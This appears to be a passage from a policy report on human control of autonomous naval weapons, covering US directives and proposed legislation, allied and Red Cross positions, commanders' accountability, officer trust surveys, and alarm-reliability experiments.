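Early choices also limit later ones. If a designer builds in a three-second veto window, the captain can decline to use that mode but can't extend the window to ten seconds. The directive makes the military services responsible for certifying that operators have been trained, so the captain also depends on the quality of that training.

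### The revision that nobody outside has seen

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days and to review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due by 3 September. No revised text was public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or completed the revision without publishing it. The 2023 version remains the latest available to the public.

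The memorandum only hints weakly at the content of the rules. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A live veto would meet that definition, but so might recalling a USV after a bad shot. The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". The accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises clear lines of accountability, but the memorandum's accountability clause concerns surveillance, free speech and civil liberties, not targeting. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some of the rules may never become public.

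*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a Pentagon plan for a four-star headquarters that would bring together the services' drone efforts and begin operating by October 2027, though it would need legislation. The command might eventually influence how captains use autonomous weapons, but the published milestones cover its leadership, careers and buying powers.

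### What Congress proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put more detail into law. In its draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, it kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), covered systems would have to:

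- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement
- have fail-safes that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the most useful part for trust, because captains could learn much more about rare errors from every ship's near misses than from one ship's experience.

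The committee's language largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill is less strict than a summary of it suggests. It sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment" based on the risk to life if the weapon fails, with little or no risk at level 1 and moderate to high risk at level 2. The definitions don't specify what a person must do at either level.

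The Coons–Reed bill's exceptions matter more at sea. The current directive exempts a gun that defends a ship from senior review but still requires it to allow appropriate human judgment. The bill would exempt such weapons from its human-judgment and monitoring requirements too, though a general ban on autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment would remain. Its exceptions include supervised weapons against saturation attacks, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, and mines. The bill would also allow a weapon that nobody monitors continuously if the secretary of defense determined that it was safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and notified Congress. Any of the defence committees could block it by objecting within 30 days.

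That last exception is sensible in principle, because it depends on whether supervision improves the result. But it would be hard to apply to a weapon that has never been in combat, because the comparison would rest on simulations. The office that would check such tests may also have fewer staff, because the Pentagon proposed in its budget request to cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Other bills focused on who answers for a mistake. The phrase about ultimate responsibility comes from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would give the Pentagon 90 days to write chain-of-command rules for each weapon system that uses AI to recommend or engage targets.

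A House subcommittee's draft from May covered the same subjects as the Senate text but left far more for the Pentagon to decide. It would give the department a year to revise the directive to include "realistic and combat-effective requirements for operator intervention" and rules on keeping an audit trail.

It is unclear whether the Senate provisions survived the negotiations. In the House Rules Committee text of 8 December, no section title in the research and testing part is about human judgment in weapons, but rules of this kind could equally belong under acquisition or AI. For now, the Senate's list is a proposal, and the directive still governs.

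### Britain, the Red Cross and the UN

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It accepts that this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The policy is therefore about as flexible as the American one, and a commander who confines a USV to a small area for six hours could claim to meet it.

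The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a much stricter position in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand or predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use, and allow use only where no civilians are present. It also insists on timely human intervention, so limits set before a mission would be necessary but not enough.

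Suppose the commander of the patrol in the previous section had set the USV to keep attacking missile boats after losing its link. At 09:25, it finds a second boat.

| Rule | Would it permit the attack? |
|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Yes, if senior officials had approved the weapon for this use |
| Coons–Reed bill | Only under the exception for weapons that nobody monitors continuously |
| British policy | Possibly, if the limits set at 02:00 count as enough human involvement |
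| Red Cross position | No, because nobody could intervene in time |

All four would still require the attack to comply with the law of war, but they differ on whether a decision made at 02:00 can replace one made at 09:25.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Their expert group had to settle the elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. Its mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others support. The UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states want regulation or a ban.

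Drafts from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines terms preferred by different governments. US diplomats have long favoured "judgment", which a commander can exercise in advance, over "control", which suggests an ability to affect the weapon later. The drafts also listed limits on targets, duration and area. Adopting that wording would give navies a shared list of limits to set, but each navy would still choose its own.

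### A legal minimum or the commander's discretion?

Supporters of a legal minimum argue that the pressure to relax a threshold is greatest in the most dangerous moments. A captain who has just seen another ship hit will find reasons to let the machine do more. A law passed in peacetime protects against that pressure and against quiet changes by the Pentagon, which can rewrite a directive without a vote in Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged Congress to ensure that members of the armed forces hold final authority over lethal autonomous weapons.

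Accountability is another reason for a clear threshold. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the United States could be legally and ethically exposed if an autonomous system killed civilians with no clear human decision-maker in the chain. A vague standard makes this problem worse, because an investigator can't easily show that someone broke it. The Senate bill has the same weakness. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it essentially bans autonomous lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so what it prohibits depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

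The first argument for leaving the threshold to the captain's discretion is time. In the earlier example, a manual shot would be 40 seconds too late against a missile flying at 900 metres per second. A law requiring consent for every shot would leave the ship to take the hit or depend on decoys. A captain also knows things that a legislator can't, such as whether the airliners are running late today or half the watch is exhausted. And a formal rule adds little safety if a tired sailor approves every shot by reflex.

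These arguments mostly concern different decisions. The argument from time is very strong for incoming missiles and weak for attacks on ships, which usually allow minutes to decide. A sensible law could require consent before a weapon attacks anything likely to have people aboard, with a narrow exception for an attack already under way, and let the captain decide how to respond to missiles. It could also require every weapon to record what it detected and why it fired, which needn't delay the shot. The harder cases are crewed aircraft and boats that approach quickly. The exception would mostly be used for these, and lawyers would argue about when it applies.

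### The captain answers for the ship

Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship is "absolute" unless a competent authority has relieved the officer of it. Captains can delegate tasks, but they remain responsible for the safety and efficiency of the whole command. A captain can lose the job because a watch officer caused a collision while the captain was asleep. By the same logic, the captain answers for a missile that Aegis fires under a doctrine statement the captain activated.

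Criminal liability is narrower. Under international law, commanders can be held criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to a machine, which can't commit a crime. If a USV sank a ferry, a prosecutor would probably have to show that the commander's own conduct was criminal, such as knowingly releasing the weapon into a crowded strait. An honest misjudgment can end a commander's career, but it usually isn't a war crime.

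Some people conclude that if captains are blamed for whatever the weapon does, they will refuse to delegate and will either want to approve each shot themselves or leave the system off. This could happen even when the machine makes fewer mistakes than the crew, because captains may find it easier to defend their own mistake than one they let a machine make.

Under the cost rule, the earlier cut-off was 0.80, with *W* at 100 and *M* at 25. If the captain's fear of blame adds 50 to *W*, the cost of a wrong engagement, the cut-off rises to 150/175, or 0.86, and the ship holds fire on some contacts that it should engage. But captains can also be blamed for missed threats. If that fear adds 25 to *M* and nothing to *W*, the cut-off falls to 100/150, or 0.67. Accountability therefore makes captains more cautious about automatic fire only if they expect more blame for a wrong engagement than for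 a missed threat.

The US Navy's record doesn't clearly support that expectation. After Iraqi missiles hit the frigate *Stark* in 1987 without the ship firing back, the Navy relieved its captain and reprimanded him. After the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner the following year, it punished nobody. Two cases from the 1980s can't establish a rule, and a human made the decision in both. US rules of engagement also oblige commanders to defend their units, so a captain who leaves an automatic mode off during a missile attack has to answer for that too.

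Direct evidence on how blame affects a captain's choice of mode is scarce. The operators Montgomery interviewed gave technical reasons for wanting a human break before Aegis fired, not fear for their careers. Officers have answered survey questions about regulation and blame, but they could not lose a command over their answers. In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability more directly by having students perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid. The students showed less automation bias when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This suggests that accountability can make people check a machine more carefully, but it doesn't show that they would switch it off. The students also had far less to lose than a captain does.

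### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a **moral crumple zone**. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

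Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and the crash of Air France 447. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because of an indicator light in the control room, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the operators had acted on misleading information.

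The 2017 collision between the destroyer *John S. McCain* and a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors, shows a similar pattern. The crew had become confused about which touchscreen console controlled the steering. The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, as did the chief petty officer responsible for training on the console. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the main cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures. It also found that the touchscreen's design made errors more likely. The captain was partly responsible for preparing the crew, so the blame wasn't entirely misplaced, but disciplining people on the ship dealt with only part of the cause.

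An operator with only three seconds to veto a shot is in an even worse position. If the gun hits a friendly helicopter, the log will show that the operator could have stopped the gun and didn't, but it may not show that the display labelled the helicopter as a missile or that two other alarms were sounding. Requiring the operator's approval doesn't necessarily protect the operator either, since the person who pressed the button is the easiest to find. Keeping a human in the loop can therefore make blame easier to assign without improving the decision. The Senate's proposed records of target-selection logic would help if they also captured what the operator saw and how long the operator had to decide.

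### Responsibility for decisions made earlier

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly answer for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. He reasoned that its designers couldn't foresee what it would do, its commander couldn't control it, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. The usual reply is that people can answer for what they decided before the weapon fired. In a 2013 reply to Sparrow, Marcus Schulzke proposed dividing responsibility among the developers and the chain of command according to how each had shaped what the weapon could do.

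The directive is compatible with this reply because it imposes duties of care on those who authorise and direct the use of a weapon as well as those who operate it. Devitt's advance control directive would put the commander's share of responsibility in writing. On the invented patrol, the commander would answer for the firing area, the six-hour limit and the order to keep the gun active without a link. A designer would answer for software that mistook trawlers for missile boats in calm seas and good light, and senior officials would answer for approving it without a test against trawlers.

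This could also make officers more willing to use the system, since they would answer for limits they chose and understood rather than for anything the machine might do. No naval study has tested this. The Navy would also have to accept that a captain's "absolute" responsibility does not rule out serious consequences for people ashore, which the *McCain* case suggests is difficult.

The reply works only if people had real choices and enough information when they made them. A captain can fairly answer for activating a tested doctrine package near a busy air route, but not for an error rate that the Navy measured and kept from the ship, or for an automatic mode that the fleet commander ordered the ship to use. The fleet commander should answer for that order, even if the captain's name is in the log.

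## What officers say makes them trust an autonomous weapon

Most of the direct evidence on what would make officers trust an autonomous weapon comes from surveys. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Army War College, ran the most detailed one. He surveyed officers at that college and the Naval War College, most of them aged 36 to 55. The US military draws its generals and admirals from these colleges, so some of the respondents may later help set the intervention thresholds that ship captains work under.

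### How the experiment worked

If a researcher simply asks officers what matters to them, they will probably say that accuracy, human control and civilian lives all do. That doesn't show how they would trade one against another. Lushenko therefore used a **conjoint experiment**, in which people rate whole packages of features that a computer has put together at random. The officers read about an imaginary war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. The technology had nine features:

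- its platform (on land, in the air or in space)
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its autonomy
- how many civilians died
- how many American soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- whether it came under no regulation, US regulation or international regulation
- which other country also used it, such as China or France.

Each officer rated nine packages from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). One package might describe a fully autonomous strike drone that had maximum precision, killed 20 to 22 civilians and was unregulated. Another might describe a partly autonomous satellite that relayed messages.

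The computer picked each feature independently, so the fully autonomous and partly autonomous systems had much the same mix of the other eight features. Lushenko could therefore compare the two groups' average ratings, and any consistent difference should come from the autonomy. The drawback is that some packages made little sense, such as a message relay that killed civilians.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier article about what appears to be the same survey, reports that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, which produced more than 800 ratings. They were a convenience sample of officers whom Lushenko could reach, and don't represent the US military or either service. They seem to have answered with some care, since their answers agreed 87% of the time when Lushenko showed them the same package twice.

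### What raised and lowered trust

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which one step of the original scale equals 0.25 and the midpoint is 0.5.

| Change in the imaginary system | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| The most civilian deaths, instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision, instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy, instead of partial human control | −0.09 |
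| International regulation, instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection, instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission, instead of medium | +0.05 |
| A different platform, or a different country also using it | No clear change |

Mean trust was 0.70 at the highest level of precision, 0.62 at the middle level and 0.59 at the lowest. The margins of error around the two lower scores overlap, so only the highest level clearly raised trust. If officers judge naval weapons the same way, a navy that improves its software may gain little trust until the software is excellent.

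Officers' trust averaged 0.68 for systems with partial human control and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, with manually operated systems in between, so more human control didn't always bring more trust. The gap between partial control and full autonomy was fairly small, about a third of a step on the five-point scale, and even the fully autonomous systems scored above the midpoint.

These averages include harmless jobs such as relaying messages. When Lushenko looked at full autonomy and strikes together, the combination lowered trust by 0.12. One officer wrote that AI should never have the final "GO/NOGO decision". Another wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. In the table, maximum precision raises trust by more than full autonomy lowers it, but comments like these suggest that some officers wouldn't accept that trade for a weapon.

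Civilian deaths affected trust most. At the highest level of civilian deaths, average trust fell to 0.47, just below the midpoint. Above 20 to 22 deaths, officers marked a system down however much it contributed to the mission. One officer said they would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Under the earlier cost rule, that view makes *W* equal to *M* when a wrong engagement and a missed threat would kill the same number of people, so the ship should fire at any probability above 0.5. Probably few captains would endorse that figure, which is a reason to be careful about turning survey comments into thresholds.

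### Limits for a commander at sea

Lushenko's scenario concerned the Army, and the experiment compared only land, air and space platforms. The platform made no clear difference to trust, which gives some hope that the results also apply at sea. But the nine features tested left out much that matters on a ship, including whether the system works when the satellite link drops and whether sailors will trust it so much that they stop thinking. Babick, writing about AI on destroyers, thinks an executive officer would ask about both.

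The experiment also can't show whether officers prefer consent or veto, because its middle level of autonomy kept "a degree of human control", which could describe either arrangement.

Another problem is that the officers gave their ratings after learning how many civilians had died and how many soldiers the system had saved. A captain deciding whether to activate an automatic mode has only a forecast. The largest effect in the table therefore partly measures how officers judge a system after a disaster, and is weaker evidence of what would persuade them to switch it on.

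Lushenko presents the 2026 results as evidence about "strategic-level" decisions, such as advice to leaders during a crisis, but the 2024 article describes partnership with machines on the battlefield. The officers read only about a "military technology", so it seems at least as natural to interpret their answers as being about the battlefield. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes probably apply at every level of war, but invites researchers who disagree to test strategic decisions separately.

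Finally, the officers rated their trust without actually delegating anything to a weapon. Lushenko acknowledges that they were not tired or frightened, and they were surveyed only once. He cites research in which people's initially high trust in AI declined as the systems made mistakes, so an officer who expressed trust in a classroom might lose it after the first false alarm at sea.

### Cadets and officers in other countries

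In November 2023 Lushenko gave the experiment to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The nearly 500 who completed it trusted the systems more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. That could matter on a warship, where a junior officer may be at the console when the captain's automatic mode makes a mistake.

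Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, question the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. Lushenko cites the study as further evidence that people in uniform don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. In Australia, Galliott and Wyatt surveyed officer cadets and midshipmen in 2019 about their willingness to deploy alongside autonomous weapons, but Lushenko considers such surveys more descriptive than experimental. They can record an attitude without showing which feature of a weapon caused it.

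Miron and colleagues (2025) studied senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. According to Lushenko, these officers' attitudes depended on largely the same factors as the Americans', whether the AI was for tactical, operational or strategic decisions. This suggests that the American results don't just reflect one country's military culture, though the two groups could still weigh those factors differently.

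Surveys of Finnish officers give a better idea of where a threshold might go. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen report surveys of the Finnish general staff course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 respondents, 69% of those invited, came from every branch of the armed forces and the border guard. They strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks if a human stayed involved. Many said they could rely on an AI system's picture of the battlefield if people had tested the system enough and could understand how it worked.

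Turunen and Keinonen summarise this as support for a human *on* the loop. But in many of the written answers, officers said that humans should always have the last word, especially over lethal force. That sounds more like requiring a human's consent before firing than giving a human the power to veto. The officers may not have been thinking about the difference. A navy that quoted the summary as support for automatic fire would be reading too much into it.

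The Finnish answers also changed quickly. By autumn 2025, most respondents wanted to use AI as widely as possible, partly because they thought restrictions would only give an enemy the advantage. Lushenko's figures date from October 2023, and AI has improved a lot since then, so American officers' views may have changed too.

#### When troops are under fire

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald studied remotely piloted drones, a more familiar technology than autonomous weapons. They surveyed Americans who coordinate air strikes for troops on the ground, and published the results in 2017 and 2019. The respondents preferred aircraft with a pilot aboard when friendly troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings.

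At sea, danger tends to strengthen the case for automation, because a ship under missile attack may need automatic fire to survive. This doesn't conflict with the preference of Schneider and Macdonald's respondents for crewed aircraft over remotely piloted drones, since a human controls the weapons on both. The respondents were choosing where the human should be, so their preference is more relevant to USVs than to Aegis or Phalanx. The captain of a destroyer under attack may want a crewed escort nearby even if an uncrewed one has the same missiles and an equally good operator.

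### What naval studies add

There is less research on trust at sea, and most of it concerns uncrewed vehicles rather than the guns and missiles on warships. The study closest to Lushenko's question comes from NATO's maritime research centre in Italy. *Exploring Trust in Unmanned Systems with the Maritime Unmanned System Trust Game* (2022), by de Rosa and Strode, describes a wargame about hunting submarines with crewed and uncrewed forces. The players were military personnel and civilians with experience of maritime operations and autonomy. They first sorted cards to rank what mattered for trust, then decided what to deploy as the threat increased.

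Civilians and military players both ranked reliability and failure rates highest, but they disagreed about much of the rest. Civilians put predictability third and transparency tenth, while military players put them thirteenth and fourteenth. The military players cared more about the user's competence, expertise and experience. They gave little weight to the user's workload, which worried de Rosa and Strode because changes in workload can leave people poorly prepared to take over from a machine.

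Montgomery, the US Navy commander who interviewed Aegis operators, concluded instead that people can trust a machine with lethal force only if its actions are predictable and they can trace how it decided on them. The type of decision may explain the disagreement. An operator whose system may shoot down an aircraft can't tolerate the odd behaviour that a planner can accept from an underwater drone sent to listen for submarines.

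When the players in the NATO game had to choose forces, endurance and the user's awareness of the situation influenced their decisions most. Failure rates, which they had ranked near the top for trust, played only a small part. Some difference was inevitable, because the ranking cards covered only trust, while the game also included practical considerations such as endurance and secrecy. But failure rates also fell behind other trust factors, including workload and the physical environment, perhaps because the players assumed that any system in the game worked. De Rosa and Strode don't report how many people played, so the exact rankings deserve little weight. Still, the game suggests that the factors people say matter for trust may not be the ones that determine their choices.

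#### Does the level of automation matter?

In an experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Anderson (2021, *Technology Trust*) varied the level of automation of three systems and the information that people received about them. In high-risk scenarios, the level of automation did not affect trust, whereas Lushenko found a moderate effect. Operational information from the system did affect trust, and Anderson concluded that trust couldn't develop without it.

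Anderson measured trust by how useful and easy to use people found a system and whether they intended to use it. Lushenko asked officers to rate their trust directly, so they could rate a system lower because it was fully autonomous, even if they thought it useful. Anderson's result suggests that commanders might accept a veto mode if the console clearly shows what the weapon is doing, but it doesn't show that they would be right to accept it.

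*Technology Trust* (Anderson and Mun, 2021) describes informal interviews, held before the research, with a small group of active-duty personnel and veterans who had used technology that could seriously injure them if it failed, and in some cases had. These users wanted hands-on experience with a technology before they trusted it, and its reputation within the team counted as much as their own experience. They preferred simple systems with only the necessary features, and often chose older ones they already trusted.

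If that is typical, Phalanx has an advantage over a newer and more capable system, because it is simple and crews have known it for decades. The interviews also reflect experience that Lushenko's experiment left out. Its participants answered a questionnaire about an imaginary weapon, so none of them had used it or heard a shipmate complain about it.

*Trust and Understandability in Autonomous and Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, a 2019 thesis by Adesanya and Shivashankar from the same school, deals with USVs directly. It links the low adoption of autonomous USVs to distrust, and finds a relationship between how understandable a vessel is and how readily people adopt it. But that relationship comes from a mathematical model, not from asking the officers who would command such vessels.

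### Approving a weapon without trusting it

In October 2023, Lushenko ran a second experiment at the two war colleges, asking officers about support as well as trust (Lushenko 2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). Four of the five groups read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth, a baseline group, read a version without these details.

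Officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8% below the baseline group's, and their support was 18.3% below. When humans oversaw the strategic decisions, trust was 10.5% below the baseline. Oddly, of the four types, officers most supported AI that made tactical decisions under machine oversight, which Lushenko calls "minotaur warfare," and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

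Lushenko calls this a serious problem and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they don't believe in. That is possible, since Army and Navy plans rely on such systems. Lushenko also thinks officers expect faster targeting to help defeat a strong enemy.

However, the gap between trust and approval may make sense, because approval also depends on the alternatives. For example, a captain might expect an automatic mode to stop 70% of the missiles in a large raid, and the crew firing manually to stop 40%. The captain could reasonably distrust a system that lets 30% of the missiles through and still approve its use.

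Two captains could give identical answers to Lushenko's questions but use the weapon differently, depending on which of the two explanations applies to them. A captain who compares alternatives would leave the automatic mode off on ordinary days and switch it on in a raid, much as Captain Galluch described for Aegis. A captain who approves out of obligation might praise the system in a survey and then find reasons to keep a human check on every shot.

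Surveys are therefore a poor guide to how often commanders will delegate. Even the general level of trust is uncertain. Lushenko describes the officers in this experiment as generally distrustful, yet in the conjoint experiment, run in the same month at the same colleges, average trust was mostly above the midpoint. Differences in wording and in the amount of information provided probably explain much of the gap. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable, so it is fairly safe to say that these officers preferred precise systems to imprecise ones, but not that 60% or 70% of them would activate a particular mode.

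A better survey would describe a specific raid, give the error rates of the crew and the machine, and ask officers which mode they would choose. Researchers would still have to put the same officers in a simulator to see whether they did what they said they would. Samotin's test of 236 West Point cadets for automation bias was also a survey experiment.

### Regulation and blame

Officers in the conjoint experiment trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones, and having some regulation seems to have mattered much more than who wrote it. Average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with US regulation, a difference too small to mean anything. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, and some officers did say they wanted outside oversight to ensure compliance with international law.

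Officers who thought Congress should approve military uses of AI also showed more trust, by 0.14. This evidence is weaker, because the result isn't statistically significant by the usual standard, and Lushenko didn't assign that opinion at random, so these officers may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Lushenko suggests that political approval may reassure commanders because it could shield them from blame if something goes wrong. If so, a clear legal threshold might make captains more willing to use automatic modes, and critics who expect regulation to slow the military down would be partly wrong. But regulation could also raise trust because officers expect regulated weapons to be better tested. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it never varied who would be held responsible for a mistake. The Finnish survey can't separate them either, because officers were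 told to assume that the law allowed each use and that other NATO members had approved something similar.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) measured blame in three survey experiments with the American public, varying how much of the work a human or a machine did. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone operator less as the machine's autonomy increased. Their trust in the system's reliability barely changed, but they had less of the kind of trust people place in one another.

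Lushenko's single question about trust could have measured either kind of trust, so the drop of 0.09 under full autonomy doesn't necessarily mean that officers expected autonomous systems to fail more often. Some may have felt that a machine shouldn't be making the decision at all, and better test results would do little to change their minds.

The public's answers also partly conflict with the idea of the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a machine's mistake. Respondents blamed that human somewhat less when the machine had done more. The public might therefore have more sympathy for an operator with three seconds to veto a shot than Elish's cases suggest, although a naval inquiry could be harsher.

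The result is harder to interpret for captains, because Zwald and colleagues asked about the drone's operator, not the officer who authorised its use. If the operator is blamed less, that officer could be blamed more. Since a US Navy captain remains responsible for the whole ship, switching a gun to automatic might shield the sailor at the console from blame but leave the captain with more of it. An experiment could test this by keeping the mistake the same, varying whether the weapon needed a human's consent to fire or allowed a human to veto it, and asking serving officers how much they would blame the operator, the captain and the people who approved the weapon.

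## How the threshold changes what people do with the system

Behavioural experiments give a better idea than surveys do of how officers would treat a system after a month of false alarms. However, most of the experiments tested students or other civilians, and none put a captain in charge of live weapons.

The threshold affects behaviour partly because it determines how often the system interrupts the crew and how often those interruptions are false alarms. In an invented example, a ship's software examines 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile. With a low cut-off, it flags 99% of the hostile contacts and 2% of the others, compared with 90% and 0.2% with a high cut-off.

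| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | About 30 | About 11 |
| False flags | About 20 | About 2 |
| Hostile contacts never flagged | 0.1 | 1 |
| Missed threats under consent, if the operator answers 90% of flags | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Wrong engagements under veto, if the operator answers 90% of flags | 2 | 0.2 |

At the low cut-off, two flags in three are false even though the error rate is only 2%, because harmless contacts outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1. In quieter waters, with one hostile contact in 1,000, about 95% of the flags would be false.

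The last two rows assume that operators are always right when they answer. If so, the low cut-off suits consent, because an unanswered false flag does no harm, and the high cut-off suits veto. But operators may answer fewer flags when most are false. If the share answered fell from 90% to below about 82% as a result, the low cut-off would miss more threats than the high one under consent.

### Responding to alarms and relaxing without them

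*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is relaxing when it doesn't. This sense of reliance is narrower than the one used so far. In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance. If an alarm never misses, the operator can safely ignore the raw data while the alarm is silent, however many false alarms it gives.

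Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested this with 39 student pilots. Each flew a simulated drone, reported on assigned targets, searched for camouflaged ones and watched a set of gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alarm for the failures and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were only 60% reliable. One erred mostly by sounding falsely and the other mostly by missing failures. When a failure happened while the pilots were busy inspecting a target, the results were:

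| Alarm | Failures detected | Average time to respond | Average time before looking at the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 seconds | 4 seconds |

Busy pilots did worse with either unreliable alarm than with none. Those who had heard false alarms were slow to look at the gauges, and Wickens and colleagues estimate that they then took another 7.5 seconds to check that the alarm was real. A missile at 300 metres per second would travel more than 2 kilometres in that time. When the pilots weren't busy, every group detected every failure, so the problem may not show up during a quiet watch.

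Pilots whose alarm missed failures looked promptly when it did sound, but they had trouble relaxing in quiet periods, when they spent 18.6% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 5.7% for pilots with a perfect alarm. They also found fewer camouflaged targets (61% against 82%), but there were so few pilots that this difference may be due to chance.

Contrary to the theory, the pilots with false alarms also watched the gauges more than those with a perfect alarm did. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) followed this up in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* with 32 undergraduates. The students kept a cursor on a moving target while working out whether a gauge was outside its safe range. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. One group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed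 32 of the 40 failures.

The students with false alarms tracked the target less accurately than those with a perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent and they had no reason to check the gauge. They were also worse than students with no alarm at distinguishing failures from normal readings, scoring 2.04 against 3.03 on a standard measure of sensitivity. The group whose alarm missed failures scored 2.61, which was not reliably different from the score with no alarm. False alarms therefore impaired both responses, while misses only made students less likely to relax when the alarm was silent.

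One likely reason is that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never learn of a miss. A crew that investigates 20 harmless contacts has 20 reasons to doubt the software, but if the software misses a patrol boat that then turns away, the crew sees no sign of the error.

Designers usually set an alarm's cut-off low to be safe, but the experiments show that some of that safety is lost when a busy person has to respond. These results don't prove that a navy should choose the high cut-off, because the students knew which kind of mistake to expect and a miss in the laboratory did no harm.

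### Deciding whether to shoot

The closest laboratory task to a ship's identification problem comes from infantry research. Bryant's *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009) summarises a Canadian defence project that included an experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009). The experiment simulated a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser query to a target, which a friendly soldier's transponder answers. If no answer comes, the device shows "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment. A warship faces the same ambiguity when an aircraft doesn't answer an IFF query.

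Wang and colleagues had 24 university students decide whether to shoot at figures in a simulation, with and without the device. They varied the device's reliability and told only half the students how reliable it was. They calculated how readily an ideal shooter would fire at each level of reliability and compared the students with that standard. This is a better measure than counting how often people agree with a machine, since someone can agree with it too often.

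The students who knew the device's reliability adjusted their firing more appropriately than the others, who had difficulty estimating it. Students who believed the device was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not closely related. Bryant takes this to mean that trust links the two, although correlations among 24 people can't establish that.

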